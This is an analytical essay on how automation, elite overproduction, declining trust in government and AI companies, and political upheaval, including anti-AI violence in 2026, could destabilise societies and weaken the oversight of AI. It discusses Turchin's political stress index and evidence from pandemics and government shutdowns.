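Jack Goldstone, who led the Task Force study of political instability, argues in *Demographic Structural Theory* (2017) that revolutions came in waves because rapid population growth could strain a farming society at every level at once. It raised rents, lowered wages, crowded the cities and put pressure on the state's finances. It also increased the number of families seeking official posts just when the state could least afford to create them. The population had grown substantially in the half century before every major revolution or rebellion that Goldstone examined between 1500 and 1900, but had barely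 grown in the quiet periods.

England before the civil war of the 1640s was the most detailed case. Supporters of the king and of Parliament came from the same regions, the same classes and sometimes the same families, so the war looks more like a competition for elite positions than a conflict between classes. Goldstone set out the full version of what is now called structural-demographic theory in *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World* (1991). According to the theory, states break down when a poor population, a divided elite and a government short of money coincide. The American Sociological Association gave the book its main award, but most historians rejected it. Lawrence Stone attacked it in the *New York Review of Books*, although he had written in 1965 about the growing number of people seeking elite positions before the English revolution.

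*Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability* (Turchin, 2013) applies the theory to the modern United States, where population growth matters less. According to Turchin, the main cause there is that wages have lagged behind economic growth since the 1970s. The money that workers do not receive goes to owners and managers, so more people become rich, and some of them want political power. The share of American households worth more than $10 million (in 1995 dollars) rose from 0.08% in 1983 to 0.40% in 2007. The number of candidates for the House of Representatives rose from 1,233 in 2000 to 1,897 in 2010, for the same 435 seats. But 2010 was the year of the Tea Party revolt inside the Republican Party, and by 2012 the number had fallen to 1,711.

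### Why frustrated graduates may matter more than poor workers

In an essay on AI written after the release of ChatGPT, Turchin argues that popular discontent threatens a government only when breakaway members of the elite organise it. An unemployed lawyer may be no angrier than a laid-off warehouse worker, but knows how to draft a manifesto, raise money, file a lawsuit and reach a journalist. Earlier waves of automation mostly hurt men without degrees, who lacked such leaders and could only vote for populists. AI threatens the jobs of people with advanced degrees, so Turchin expects it to be far more destabilising.

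Turchin points out that Robespierre, Lenin and Castro were all lawyers, as were Lincoln and Gandhi. This is weak evidence, because lawyers are common in all kinds of politics, including among defenders of the existing order. More than half of American presidents have been lawyers. In the interview with Grossmann, Turchin adds Mao, who trained as a schoolteacher. Leaders can also come from the working class. Lech Wałęsa, who led Poland's Solidarity movement against communism, was an electrician, though his closest advisers included a historian and a journalist.

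Goldstone (2023), in *A review essay on End Times*, highlights a better comparison from Turchin's 2023 book. Russia in 2011, Ukraine in 2014 and Belarus in 2020 all had huge protests. In Russia and Belarus, the army and senior officials stayed loyal, and the protests died down within a year. In Ukraine, powerful businessmen and parliamentary leaders joined the opposition, and the president fled. So a split in the elite may well decide whether protest brings down a government. But the people who changed sides in Ukraine already had money and office, so the comparison is weak evidence about graduates who have neither.

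The Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in Tunisia in December 2010, provides better evidence about graduates. In *Why Was the Arab World Poised for Revolution?* (2012), the economists Filipe Campante and Davin Chor, who had no stake in Turchin's theory, found that Arab countries had expanded schooling quickly for decades while jobs remained scarce. This combination was most pronounced in the countries that saw major upheaval in 2011. In Tunisia, nearly a quarter of university graduates were unemployed in 2010, compared with about 13% of the whole workforce.

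Countries in the same region also share other problems, such as high food prices and ageing dictators, so Campante and Chor went on to compare individuals. In *The People Want the Fall of the Regime* (2014), they used international survey data to predict each person's income from schooling and other characteristics, then compared the prediction with what the person earned. Well-educated people who earned less than predicted were more inclined to protest. Campante and Chor attribute this partly to how little these people give up by protesting. An unemployed engineer who spends a month organising a march gives up much less than an engineer with a good job. Similarly, falling wages in Colombia's coffee districts made it cheaper to recruit fighters.

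Turchin goes further and calls the surplus of young people with advanced degrees the main force behind revolutions from 1848 to the Arab Spring. Campante and Chor's work supports a weaker claim, that educated people with poor prospects made protest more likely. Early news reports described Mohamed Bouazizi, the Tunisian fruit seller whose suicide set off the uprisings, as an unemployed graduate, but he had never finished secondary school. The governments that fell in 2011 were also dictatorships, and Tunisian graduates could not vote their president out.

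### The political stress index

Goldstone combined the three pressures into a single number for England, and Turchin revised the formula for the United States. The political stress index, written Ψ, is the product of three terms:

Ψ = MMP × EMP × SFD

The first term, mass mobilisation potential (MMP), covers the general population. Elite mobilisation potential (EMP) covers competition within the elite, and state fiscal distress (SFD) covers the government's weakness. Turchin's 2013 paper defines them as follows:

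MMP = (1/w) × (Nurb/N) × A20–29

EMP = (1/ε) × E/(sN)

SFD = (Y/G) × D

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| w | Relative wage: a worker's pay divided by GDP per head |
| N | Total population |
| Nurb | Number of people living in cities |
| A20–29 | Share of the population aged 20 to 29 |
| ε | Relative elite income: average elite income divided by GDP per head |
| E | Number of people in the elite |
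| s | Government employees per head of population, so that sN is the number of government posts |
| Y | Government debt |
| G | GDP |
| D | Public distrust of the state; for the United States, the share of people who trust the government in Washington only some of the time or never |

The mass term rises when workers receive a smaller share of what the economy produces. It also rises when more of them live in cities, where crowds gather easily, or are in their twenties, the age at which Turchin thinks people are easiest to radicalise. The elite term rises when members of the elite earn less on average or when more of them compete for each government post.

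If the number of elite positions falls by 20% and relative wages fall by 10%, the elite term rises by 25% (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25) and the mass term by about 11% (1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.11). Together, these changes raise the index by about 39% (1.25 × 1.11 ≈ 1.39).

That result holds only if the lost positions are government jobs and nothing else changes. In Turchin's model something else does change, because the elite receives whatever workers do not:

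ε = (1 − wλ)/e

Here λ is the share of the population that works, about one half, and e is the size of the elite relative to the population (E/N). If w starts at 1, a 10% fall in wages raises the elite's share of output from 0.50 to 0.55. Average elite income then rises by 10%, which eases competition within the elite. Over time the effect reverses, because low wages let more people get rich and join the elite. With Turchin's settings for the United States, and with e also starting at 1, the elite would be about 11% larger after ten years. A larger elite raises the index in two ways, because more people compete for each post and each receives a smaller share of the income.

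| Change | Index (start = 100) |
|---|---|
| Government posts fall by 20% and relative wages by 10%, with all else fixed | 139 |
| The same, but the elite receives what workers lose | 126 |
| The same, after ten years of new entrants to the elite | 156 |
| Relative wages fall by 10% and the elite receives the difference, but the lost posts are in private firms | 101 |

The last row is the most relevant to AI, and the index hardly changes there. When a law firm replaces its junior lawyers with software, the number of government posts stays the same. The partners, who are also part of the elite, keep the savings, so average elite income does not fall. Turchin's verbal theory is broader than the index because it includes people who hope to join the elite and fail. An index for AI would have to count private positions as well as public ones.

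Unemployment also affects the mass term only indirectly, by slowly lowering wages, because w measures the pay of people who have work. In the equation that Turchin fitted to American data from 1927 on, a 10% fall in the demand for labour relative to supply lowers real wages by about 16%, but only after about five years. If the critical window for AI lasts just a few years, it could close before the index rises much.

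Even if the index really rose 39%, that would not mean a 39% higher chance of revolt. Turchin drops the constants from the formula because he wants to track changes over time in one country, and nobody has established how to convert a value of the index into a probability. Goldstone compares the pressures to strain building along a geological fault. The index measures these pressures but not the events that trigger a revolt, such as Bouazizi's death, and those may be impossible to predict.

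The size of the rise also depends on the assumption that the terms should be multiplied. If each term starts at 1 and the terms are averaged instead, the same two changes raise the index by 12%. Multiplying lets any single term change the index a great deal. For example, Japan's government debt has more than tripled relative to GDP since 1990. That alone would more than triple Japan's index, and the falling share of young people offsets only part of the increase, yet Japan has had hardly any riots.

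### The forecast for 2020

In 2010 Turchin forecast in *Nature* that instability would grow in the United States and western Europe over the next decade, even though riots and demonstrations had been declining there for decades. Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, checked this forecast against a database of political events. They counted anti-government demonstrations of at least 100 people, and riots in which more than 100 people used force. Both became roughly ten times as frequent in the United States and Britain after 2010, with similar increases in France, Italy and Spain.

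The data end in 2018, so they leave out the 2020 protests over a police officer's murder of George Floyd and the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Most of the increase came from peaceful demonstrations. In the United States, riots outnumbered demonstrations in the late 1960s, but after 2010 there were about five peaceful demonstrations for every riot.

The forecast correctly predicted that unrest would rise, but it didn't say by how much, and Turchin helped evaluate its accuracy. He and Korotayev did not test the elite theory against the obvious alternative explanation, that the 2008 financial crisis caused the unrest. Funke, Schularick and Trebesch's work on earlier financial crises would also have suggested a turbulent decade. But the effect they found usually fades within ten years, which fits the American protests of 2020 less well. The elite theory could explain why the unrest lasted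 so long.

Stachowiak and Pasek (2024), in *Political Stress Index of Poland*, found that a simulated version of the index closely matched the fall of communism in Poland. Neither of their two versions shows much pressure there today. Poland had about five times as many university students in 2005 as in 1990, so even a huge expansion of higher education need not cause unrest. The economy was growing fast, and after 2004 graduates who could not find work at home could look for it elsewhere in the European Union.

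Turchin's record since 2020 is harder to judge. Grossmann pointed out in 2023 that American protest had declined and the 2022 elections had been fairly normal, and asked whether the worst was over. Turchin replied that wages and the surplus of elites had not improved, and that such periods usually last 10 to 20 years. Past cases give some reason for concern, since Goldstone reports that about 75% of the societies in which Turchin identified this pattern later broke down violently in some form. But most of them were monarchies and empires without elections, and Goldstone, who created the original theory, admits to being "anything but an objective reviewer".

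### Mounk's and Fukuyama's objections

Mounk first objects that Turchin keeps changing the meaning of "elite". In Turchin's model of America before the Civil War, people join the elite by growing rich, while in his account of modern politics the scarce positions are often public offices. Mounk quotes Francis Fukuyama, who made the same criticism in his *New York Times* review of Turchin's 2023 book. The elite is sometimes the richest 1%, sometimes the richest 10%, and sometimes anyone with a degree. If the definition can change from case to case, a researcher looking for a surplus elite can find one before almost any crisis.

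AI's expected effect depends on how "elite" is defined. If the elite is the very rich, AI may enlarge it by enriching the owners of AI companies. If it is everyone with a degree, AI may leave millions of people without the positions they expected. If it is members of Congress, AI won't change its size, because the number of seats is fixed.

Mounk also considers the theory unfalsifiable. Turchin's two American eras of instability, from the 1850s to the 1910s and from the 1970s to the present, cover most of the country's history since 1850 but leave out the turbulent 1960s. The criticism is fair for the long cycles but not for the 2010 forecast, which would have failed if protest had kept declining. Mounk adds that riots in Turchin's data for four northern states peaked between about 1825 and 1835 and then fell quickly, whereas the model shows pressure rising steeply in the 1850s. If so, part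 of the theory can be tested, and the riot data contradict it.

The third objection is that American graduates were doing well. Mounk's figures date from about 2024. The median household headed by someone with a bachelor's degree had an income of $117,600, compared with $80,610 for all households. About 5% of recent graduates aged 22 to 27 were unemployed. Many more were in jobs that did not need a degree, but the New York Fed found that this was no more common than three decades earlier. In the most prestigious careers, there have always been more would-be novelists and professors than openings, and the ratio of history doctorates to academic jobs was about as high in the 1970s.

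Finally, Mounk argues that the people who rebelled weren't the ones Turchin's theory predicts. Donald Trump's new supporters were mostly working-class voters, and his allies, such as Steve Bannon and Kash Patel, had little in common with a historian who can't find a university post. This objection is weaker than it looks, because in Turchin's theory discontented workers follow leaders from a counter-elite. Patel has a law degree, and Stewart Rhodes, who founded the Oath Keepers militia and went to prison for his part in the Capitol attack, graduated from Yale Law School. But a shortage of jobs for lawyers doesn't easily explain Rhodes's case, since a Yale law degree is one of the surest routes to a good career in America.

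### How graduates were doing by 2026

Prospects for new graduates had worsened since Mounk's figures. In the New York Fed's data for 2025, roughly 5 to 6% of recent graduates were unemployed, and a little over 40% had jobs that do not usually require a degree. Their unemployment rate was higher than that of the workforce as a whole, although for most of the period since 1990 it had been lower.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 19% employment gap by June 2026 among young people in AI-exposed occupations, which suggests the same thing. But their study groups young people by occupation, not degree, so it is only a rough guide to graduates' employment.

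Mounk is therefore still right about graduates as a class, most of whom found their first job years ago, but his claim is less secure for those who have just left university. Their situation is nothing like that of Tunisian graduates in 2010, but they compare themselves with Americans who graduated a few years earlier and found work more easily. About two million Americans earn a bachelor's degree each year, so one extra percentage point of unemployment among the last five graduating classes is about 100,000 people. That is a small share of a workforce of some 170 million, but a large pool of potential organisers for a political movement.

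### Lawyers and AI

Turchin considers new law graduates the greatest threat to American stability. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per 1,000 people in 1970 and 4 by 2010. Starting salaries for new law graduates split into two groups in the 1990s. In the 2020 figures that Turchin cites, about a quarter of reported salaries were close to $190,000 and about half were around $60,000, with almost none in between. Many graduates in the lower group owe $160,000 or more in student loans.

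The essay cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44% of legal work. In the interview with Grossmann, Turchin says that America already produces three lawyers for every position and that AI would raise this to six. The arithmetic roughly works, since losing 45% of the positions would turn three candidates per position into about five and a half. But this assumes that clients would buy no more legal work if the price fell. Many people now sign leases or go through a divorce without a lawyer because they can't afford one. Cheaper advice could bring in a lot of new business, though AI might do most of that work as well.

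The supply of lawyers can also adjust. After the 2008 recession, the number of first-year students at American law schools fell from about 52,000 in 2010 to under 40,000 in 2013. The number of lawyers per person has hardly changed since 2010. About 93% of the class of 2024 had jobs within a year of graduating, the highest rate the National Association for Law Placement had recorded. That result predates the most capable AI systems, but it is hard to reconcile with there being three lawyers for every position.

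An American law degree takes three years, so the supply of lawyers adjusts slowly. If AI removed a large share of junior legal work within two years, more than 100,000 students would already be enrolled and in debt. If the change took fifteen years, most people who would have become surplus lawyers could choose another career, provided AI had left them one with similar pay and standing.

### A rival model based on ageing

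In *Using AI to model future societal instability*, Zeng, Blank and Schroeder at Oxford look for the source of future instability in public finances and leave education out of their model. They start from the share of people of working age, who pay most of the taxes that support the old. As that share falls, governments have to raise taxes, borrow more or cut pensions and health care. They compare four countries up to 2050 and expect a fiscal crisis in China, where the working-age share falls by about 15 percentage points from its 2010 peak. They think India will probably need higher taxes, and that Sweden and the United States will be stable. The United States can borrow more easily than others because foreign investors want dollars.

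Zeng and colleagues also doubt that disappointed graduates are dangerous. They argue that groups with high status and low pay, such as artists and teachers, have long existed without bringing down governments. They add that if Turchin were right, China should worry more than America, because the share of Chinese people with higher education is rising steeply.

The researchers' own forecast is weakly supported. It extends the trend from three recent, fairly calm years of government revenue and spending in a straight line to 2050 and assumes no large shocks, so it cannot predict a sudden break. The researchers also gave their data to Anthropic's Claude, which produced broadly similar projections, but this adds little because it used the same figures.

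The model leaves out shocks such as rapid automation, which could affect public finances much as ageing does. Taxes on personal income and payrolls bring in more than four-fifths of US federal revenue. When a company replaces its staff with software, wages become profits, which the government taxes more lightly, and the people who lose their jobs pay less tax and claim more benefits. If AI also made the economy grow quickly, the government could recover the lost revenue by taxing profits more heavily, but Congress would have to pass the increase despite opposition from the companies that had gained most.

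## When people stop accepting the authority of governments and AI companies

A government that passes a tax on AI profits also needs people to pay it. The United States audits well under 1% of individual tax returns, yet Americans pay about 85% of the tax they owe on time and without enforcement. One reason is legitimacy, the public's belief that an authority has the right to decide. A government without legitimacy has to force people to follow many more of its orders.

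### Why people obey decisions they dislike

The political scientist David Easton divided public support into two kinds in *A Systems Analysis of Political Life* (1965). People give specific support to leaders in return for results they like, such as jobs or lower prices. Diffuse support is an attachment to the system itself, a "reservoir of favorable attitudes or good will" that makes people put up with decisions that hurt them. A laid-off accountant who votes against the president but still files a tax return has withdrawn only specific support. If the accountant concludes that elections are a sham and that no president has the right to tax anyone, they have withdrawn diffuse support too.

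Easton thought that diffuse support changes slowly, because people acquire much of it in childhood, but that years of bad results can use it up. A short recession would therefore do less damage than a decade in which one government after another fails the same people. Job losses from AI could use up this support if they continued through several changes of government.

Margaret Levi, another political scientist, studied when people comply with governments. In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), a history of taxation, she calls paying tax "quasi-voluntary" because people choose to pay but know the state may punish them if they don't. They go on paying as long as they think the government keeps its side of the bargain and most other people pay too. *Consent, Dissent, and Patriotism* (1997) applies the idea to military service. French Canadians resisted conscription in the First World War far more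 than English Canadians did, partly, in Levi's account, because they thought the government had broken its promises to them.

Compliance can collapse suddenly when each party's choice depends on how many others comply, as the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Suppose ten AI companies agree to delay a dangerous kind of model. The most willing company will delay whatever the others do, the next will delay if at least one other does, and so on up to the tenth, which will delay only if all nine others do. At first all ten delay. If the most willing company then changes its mind, the tenth sees only eight others delaying and pulls out. The ninth then sees only seven and pulls out too, and this continues until no company is delaying. If the other nine had each needed only five others to delay, they would all have kept delaying after the first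 withdrawal. Inspections and fines can therefore help even when companies want to comply, because they reassure each company that its rivals are complying.

There is some direct evidence that legitimacy affects behaviour. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago, and 804 of them again a year later. Those who considered the police and courts legitimate said they broke fewer laws, and this belief predicted their behaviour better than how likely they thought they were to get caught. But Tyler relied on people's own accounts of offences such as speeding, littering and shoplifting. His finding may not apply to an AI company deciding whether to report an alarming test result, which may have billions of dollars at stake.

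### Why AI oversight depends on legitimacy

A regulator gets much of its information about an AI model from the company that built it. METR's assessment of Anthropic, for example, relied on the company's data and interviews with its staff. A company that thinks the regulator is corrupt, or is helping a competitor, has a reason to disclose only what the law requires.

Tax data suggest that a government can rely less on honest reporting when it has no other source to check. The Internal Revenue Service estimates that Americans misreport about 1% of their wages, which employers also report and withhold tax from, but about 55% of income that nobody else reports. A company's private safety tests are more like the second kind of income, since outsiders have no separate record of the results. Even a government whose authority AI companies accept therefore has good reason to inspect them, though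 its inspectors will still depend on people inside the company to tell them where to look.

Employees can disclose some of the information that a company withholds. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that ordinary whistleblower laws offer too little protection because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the employees were not yet illegal. Few engineers will risk their careers to report a dangerous model if they expect officials to ignore the warning, leak their names, or use the report against a political enemy.

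Suppose a warning does get through, and officials order a company to withdraw a model that could help someone design a pathogen. The company sues, and thousands of businesses that built products on the model lose money. For the order to hold, judges have to believe the officials' evidence, some of it secret, and the company has to obey the judges. Voters also have to accept the economic losses, even though they will never see the disaster if the order prevents it.

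France's attempt to raise fuel taxes shows how voters may react when they think a cost is unfair. The government wanted to cut carbon emissions, but it had recently cut taxes on the wealthy, and many people thought they were paying for the rich. The "yellow vest" protests began in November 2018, and the government cancelled the increase within weeks. Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre later surveyed a representative sample of French people about a carbon tax that would return the money equally to every adult. *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion* (2022) reports that most people still opposed it and overestimated what it would cost them. Opponents also tended to dismiss information showing that they would gain.

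In an emergency, the whole public may have to act within hours, by staying at home after the release of a pathogen or disconnecting computers during a cyberattack. No government has enough police to check every household, so most people have to comply voluntarily. They also have to recognise an official instruction as genuine. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of American adults in July and August 2026, only 20% said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate, and only 22% thought AI would make it easier to know what information about the government is true.

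Some kinds of oversight need much less consent. A government can block exports of AI chips or cut off a data centre's electricity whether or not most people approve, though it still needs its own officials to carry out the order.

### Trust during the COVID-19 pandemic

In 2019 the Global Health Security Index, a ranking by health-security experts, rated the United States the best-prepared country for an epidemic and Britain the second best. Neither did well when COVID-19 arrived. In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022), Thomas Bollyky, Joseph Dieleman and colleagues looked for better predictors, using data from 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. They estimated the true number of infections instead of using official case counts, because some countries tested far more than others. They then adjusted for conditions such as income, altitude and season.

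Scores on preparedness indices had no meaningful association with infection rates. Countries where people trusted the government, and especially each other, had fewer infections. Among middle-income and rich countries, those with more trust also had higher vaccination rates. If these associations were causal, raising trust in government everywhere to at least Denmark's level would have prevented about 13% of infections worldwide (range 6 to 18%), and doing the same for trust in other people would have prevented about 40% (24 to 51%). The larger figure fits Levi's account, since staying at home makes more sense to people who expect their neighbours to do the same.

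The trust surveys predate the pandemic, so the infections can't have caused the distrust. But countries with high trust differ from those with low trust in many other ways, including sick pay, housing and the quality of their administration, and no comparison of countries can adjust for all of them. Most of the variation in infection rates was also unexplained. The 13% and 40% figures are therefore better evidence that trust mattered than of how much it mattered.

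Olivier Bargain and Ulugbek Aminjonov used a stronger design in *Trust and compliance to public health policies in times of COVID-19* (2020). They used mobile phone data to compare people's movements within each European region before and after the lockdowns of March 2020. People cut non-essential trips more in regions where trust in politicians was higher before the pandemic. Other regional differences, such as how many people could work from home, could still explain part of this result.

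Robert Blair, Benjamin Morse and Lily Tsai surveyed residents of Monrovia, Liberia's capital, during the Ebola outbreak of 2014 and 2015. In *Public health and public trust* (2017), they report that people who distrusted the government were less likely to take precautions or obey restrictions. These people knew as much about Ebola as anyone else, so ignorance does not seem to explain the difference. People who had suffered more hardship during the epidemic also trusted the government less. Distrust could therefore worsen an emergency, and the added hardship could reduce trust further.

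Trust helps only if the advice is good. Swedes trust their government more than most Europeans trust theirs. In 2020, the Swedish government relied mainly on voluntary pandemic measures and kept restaurants and most schools open. By the end of that year, Sweden had roughly ten times as many COVID-19 deaths per person as Norway, though the gap narrowed later. A trusted government that wrongly declared an AI model safe could persuade many people to rely on the model.

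The pandemic studies apply most directly to an AI-related emergency in which millions of people have to change their behaviour. They are weaker evidence about routine oversight, because that depends on a few companies, their employees and the officials who supervise them.

### Trust in government and in AI companies

In 1958, 73% of Americans said they could trust the federal government at least most of the time (Pew Research Center, 2025). By September 2025 the figure was 17%, down from 22% a year earlier (*Public trust in U.S. government falls near record low, Pew finds*, 2025). The answers depend heavily on who is president, and Pew Research Center's *Trust in government by party and ideology* breaks them down for Joe Biden's last year in office and Donald Trump's return.

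| Group (including people who lean towards the party) | May 2024 (Biden) | February 2025 (Trump) | September 2025 (Trump) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 33% | 14% | 5% |
| Conservative and moderate Democrats | 36% | 15% | 14% |
| Moderate and liberal Republicans | 17% | 21% | 25% |
| Conservative Republicans | 7% | 19% | 26% |

The constitution didn't change between May 2024 and February 2025, so most of these swings must reflect specific support for whoever holds power. The political scientist Jack Citrin raised this objection to the question in 1974, arguing that many people who say they distrust "the government" merely dislike the current one. But partisanship can't explain the whole decline since 1958, because both parties have repeatedly held the presidency in that time. By 2025, only about a quarter of people on the president's own side trusted the government.

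People can give a low score and still accept the government's authority. The figure has been at or below about 30% since 2007, yet Americans have kept paying taxes and obeying the courts. The government may have little diffuse support left to draw on in a crisis, but this question can't measure how much.

Polling on AI shows a similar pattern. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly, the same share as in August 2024. Only 8% had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence. The Next Web (2026), reporting Pew's findings, says that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024.

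Gallup's annual survey with Bentley University found that Americans had also cooled towards AI after two years of improving attitudes, with the largest change among young adults (Gallup, 2026). Harici's *US public trust in artificial intelligence drops* reports that 39% now think AI does more harm than good and that 31% do not trust businesses at all to use it responsibly. The 39% is close to the 40% that Gallup recorded in 2023, so opinion has returned to its earlier level, not fallen to a new low.

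Trust in the companies has also become more partisan. In the annual Axios Harris reputation poll, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and by May 2026 the gap was 12 points (Axios, 2026). If that continues, each party may come to see AI regulation as something the other uses against it, and a change of president could switch which party's voters accept it.

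People can distrust a company and still use its products, so opinion polls don't reliably predict what people will do. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 51% of Americans had used AI to research a topic, up from 37% a year earlier.

Distrust of AI companies probably helps oversight, because voters who expect companies to hide problems have a reason to want inspectors. But oversight is harder if those voters also distrust the government, because they may not believe what the inspectors report. They may prefer a simple ban, which anyone can check, to a technical agency such as the federal body that tests AI models, whose results the public can't check.

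### Anti-AI violence in 2026

A few people went from distrust to violence. *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), written by an FBI agent, alleges that in the early hours of 10 April 2026, a 20-year-old from Texas threw a lit Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco property of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate and injured nobody. About an hour and a half later, the man allegedly struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there with incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a document listing the names and addresses of AI executives and investors.

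He pleaded not guilty in May to state charges including attempted murder and attempted arson, which carry penalties of 19 years to life (Newsday, 2026). He also faces two federal charges. In June, police were looking for a possible co-conspirator, a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, according to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026). On 8 July, a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to determine whether the evidence justifies a trial. His lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was now receiving treatment, according to *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026).

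If the charges are true, the man attacked because he feared the kind of catastrophe that oversight is supposed to prevent. One part of the document, titled "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction", discussed the danger of AI to humanity. The case is not evidence that losing work makes people violent, since he was attending community college and had a part-time job at a pizzeria.

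In a second incident, early on 12 April, someone fired a gun near Altman's home. Police arrested two people on charges of negligent discharge of a firearm and seized three guns (The Next Web, 2026), but it was unclear whether the two had targeted Altman (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

On 6 April, someone fired 13 shots at the Indianapolis home of Ron Gibson while his child was there. Gibson, a member of the City-County Council, had supported a data centre in the city's Martindale-Brightwood neighbourhood, and the attacker left a note that read "No Data Centers". Police called the shooting targeted and were getting help from the FBI, but had not identified a suspect when CBS News reported on it that week. Opposition to data centres was already widespread in the area, but Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026) describes this as the first time it had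 turned violent.

Lubrano (2026), in *A Silent Escalation*, places the attacks in a longer history that includes the Unabomber, who killed three people with homemade bombs between 1978 and 1995 in a campaign against modern technology. Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, also lists recent sabotage in Europe, including in Berlin, where a group called Vulkangruppe burned power cables and left thousands of people without electricity. Lubrano sees a quiet escalation over the past 15 years, but Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* found no clear trend in violence related to AI. Researchers can't settle the question yet because, as Lubrano points out, they have no comprehensive worldwide database of such attacks.

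Peaceful opposition is far larger than violent opposition. Collective action driven by fear for jobs has been lawful. In 2023, about 11,500 American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days and won limits on how studios may use AI. More than 100,000 people signed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Data Center Watch, a research project, counted 142 groups opposing data centres in 24 American states by early 2025, and some places have since banned new ones. In April 2026, a town of 12,000 people near St. Louis voted out every council member up for re-election after the council approved a data centre. By comparison, English farm labourers carried out about 3,000 attacks and threats in the Swing riots, in a country with roughly a twentieth of America's present population.

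The violence could still affect how governments treat peaceful critics. Axios reports that after the firebombing, both AI leaders and their critics asked whether apocalyptic warnings were making attacks more likely. Lubrano advises governments to pursue violent networks but to engage with people who worry about jobs, the environment or loss of control over AI, because repression could drive more of them to extremism. Treating such people as suspects would also discourage engineers from giving warnings that officials need.

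## How upheaval weakens the oversight of AI

An engineer's warning about a dangerous model helps only if officials can check and act on it. They have to test the model, judge how serious the result is, decide whether to restrict the model, make the company comply, and keep the restriction in place after the next election. Upheaval could interfere with each of these tasks in a different way.

| Job | What it requires | How upheaval could break it |
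|---|---|---|
| Seeing what AI systems can do | Access to the models and honest test results | Companies or political leaders withhold information |
| Judging the danger | Experts who can give unwelcome answers | Leaders appoint people for their loyalty |
| Deciding what to do | Time and attention from a few people at the top | Other emergencies crowd AI out |
| Enforcing the decision | Staff, money and legal powers | Budgets lapse and experienced people leave |
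| Keeping commitments for several years | Rules that outlast the government that made them | The next government reverses them |

AI oversight is only a few years old, and nobody has measured how unrest affects it. The best evidence comes from other kinds of government work.

### Evidence from other parts of government

A political crisis can interrupt a government's routine measurements. In October and November 2025, a budget dispute in Congress closed much of the US federal government for 43 days. The Bureau of Labor Statistics could not conduct its October household survey, so the United States has no official unemployment rate for that month, the first gap since the series began in 1948. Government testers could still examine an AI model after a closure of that length, but its developer might already have released it to millions of people.

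Leaders can also suppress information. In early 2007, Argentina's government replaced the official in charge of the consumer price index, and many economists stopped believing the published figures. Alberto Cavallo checked them in *Online and Official Price Indexes* (2013) by collecting prices from the websites of large supermarkets in five Latin American countries. Online inflation roughly matched the official rate in four of the countries but was nearly three times the official rate in Argentina. Cavallo could do this because supermarket prices are public, whereas outsiders who doubt a secret government test of an unreleased AI model can't repeat it.

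Oversight also depends on who judges the results. David Lewis's *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007) used management grades from George W. Bush's own administration to compare federal programmes run by political appointees with those run by career officials. The appointees' programmes scored lower, even though the appointees had more education and more varied experience. Career managers had spent longer in their agencies, which was associated with better scores. A president who fears disloyal officials during a crisis has a stronger reason to choose appointees, who would then be new to their agencies when experience there was most useful.

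However, loyalty has some advantages. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023), Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu matched federal personnel records with voter registrations. After the presidency changed hands, contracts overseen by procurement officers from the other party had cost overruns about 8% higher than those overseen by officers from the president's party. The researchers suspect low morale. A testing body full of experts who oppose the president may therefore also do worse work, though procurement is very different from estimating whether a model could help make a bioweapon.

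Even a well-informed government has to find time to decide. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) studied American relief for about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. It found that the United States was less likely to send help when other big stories filled the news. A disaster during the Olympics had to cause about three times as many casualties as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief. The Olympics don't change how much help victims need, so the difference must come from attention.

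Britain's political crisis over leaving the European Union drew staff away from preparing for other emergencies. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat coordinated the government's emergency planning, including for pandemics. The National Audit Office found in *The government's preparedness for the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021) that at one point 56 of the secretariat's 94 staff were preparing for a departure without a deal. Departments also postponed some of their work on pandemic flu. The Brexit work did teach officials about supply chains and crisis management, which they used when COVID-19 arrived. An AI testing team that spent a year planning for riots would probably learn less that it could use in its own work.

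Once leaders have decided, someone has to check that companies obey. Eric Zou's *Unwatched Pollution* (2021) uses satellite data to find that, in American areas where air-quality monitors ran only every sixth day, the air was about 1.6% dirtier on the days the monitors were off. The difference is small, but it suggests that polluters take advantage of predictable gaps in monitoring. A government shutdown creates a very visible gap. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect power grids, hospitals and government networks from hackers, planned to keep only about a third of its employees at work during the 2025 shutdown.

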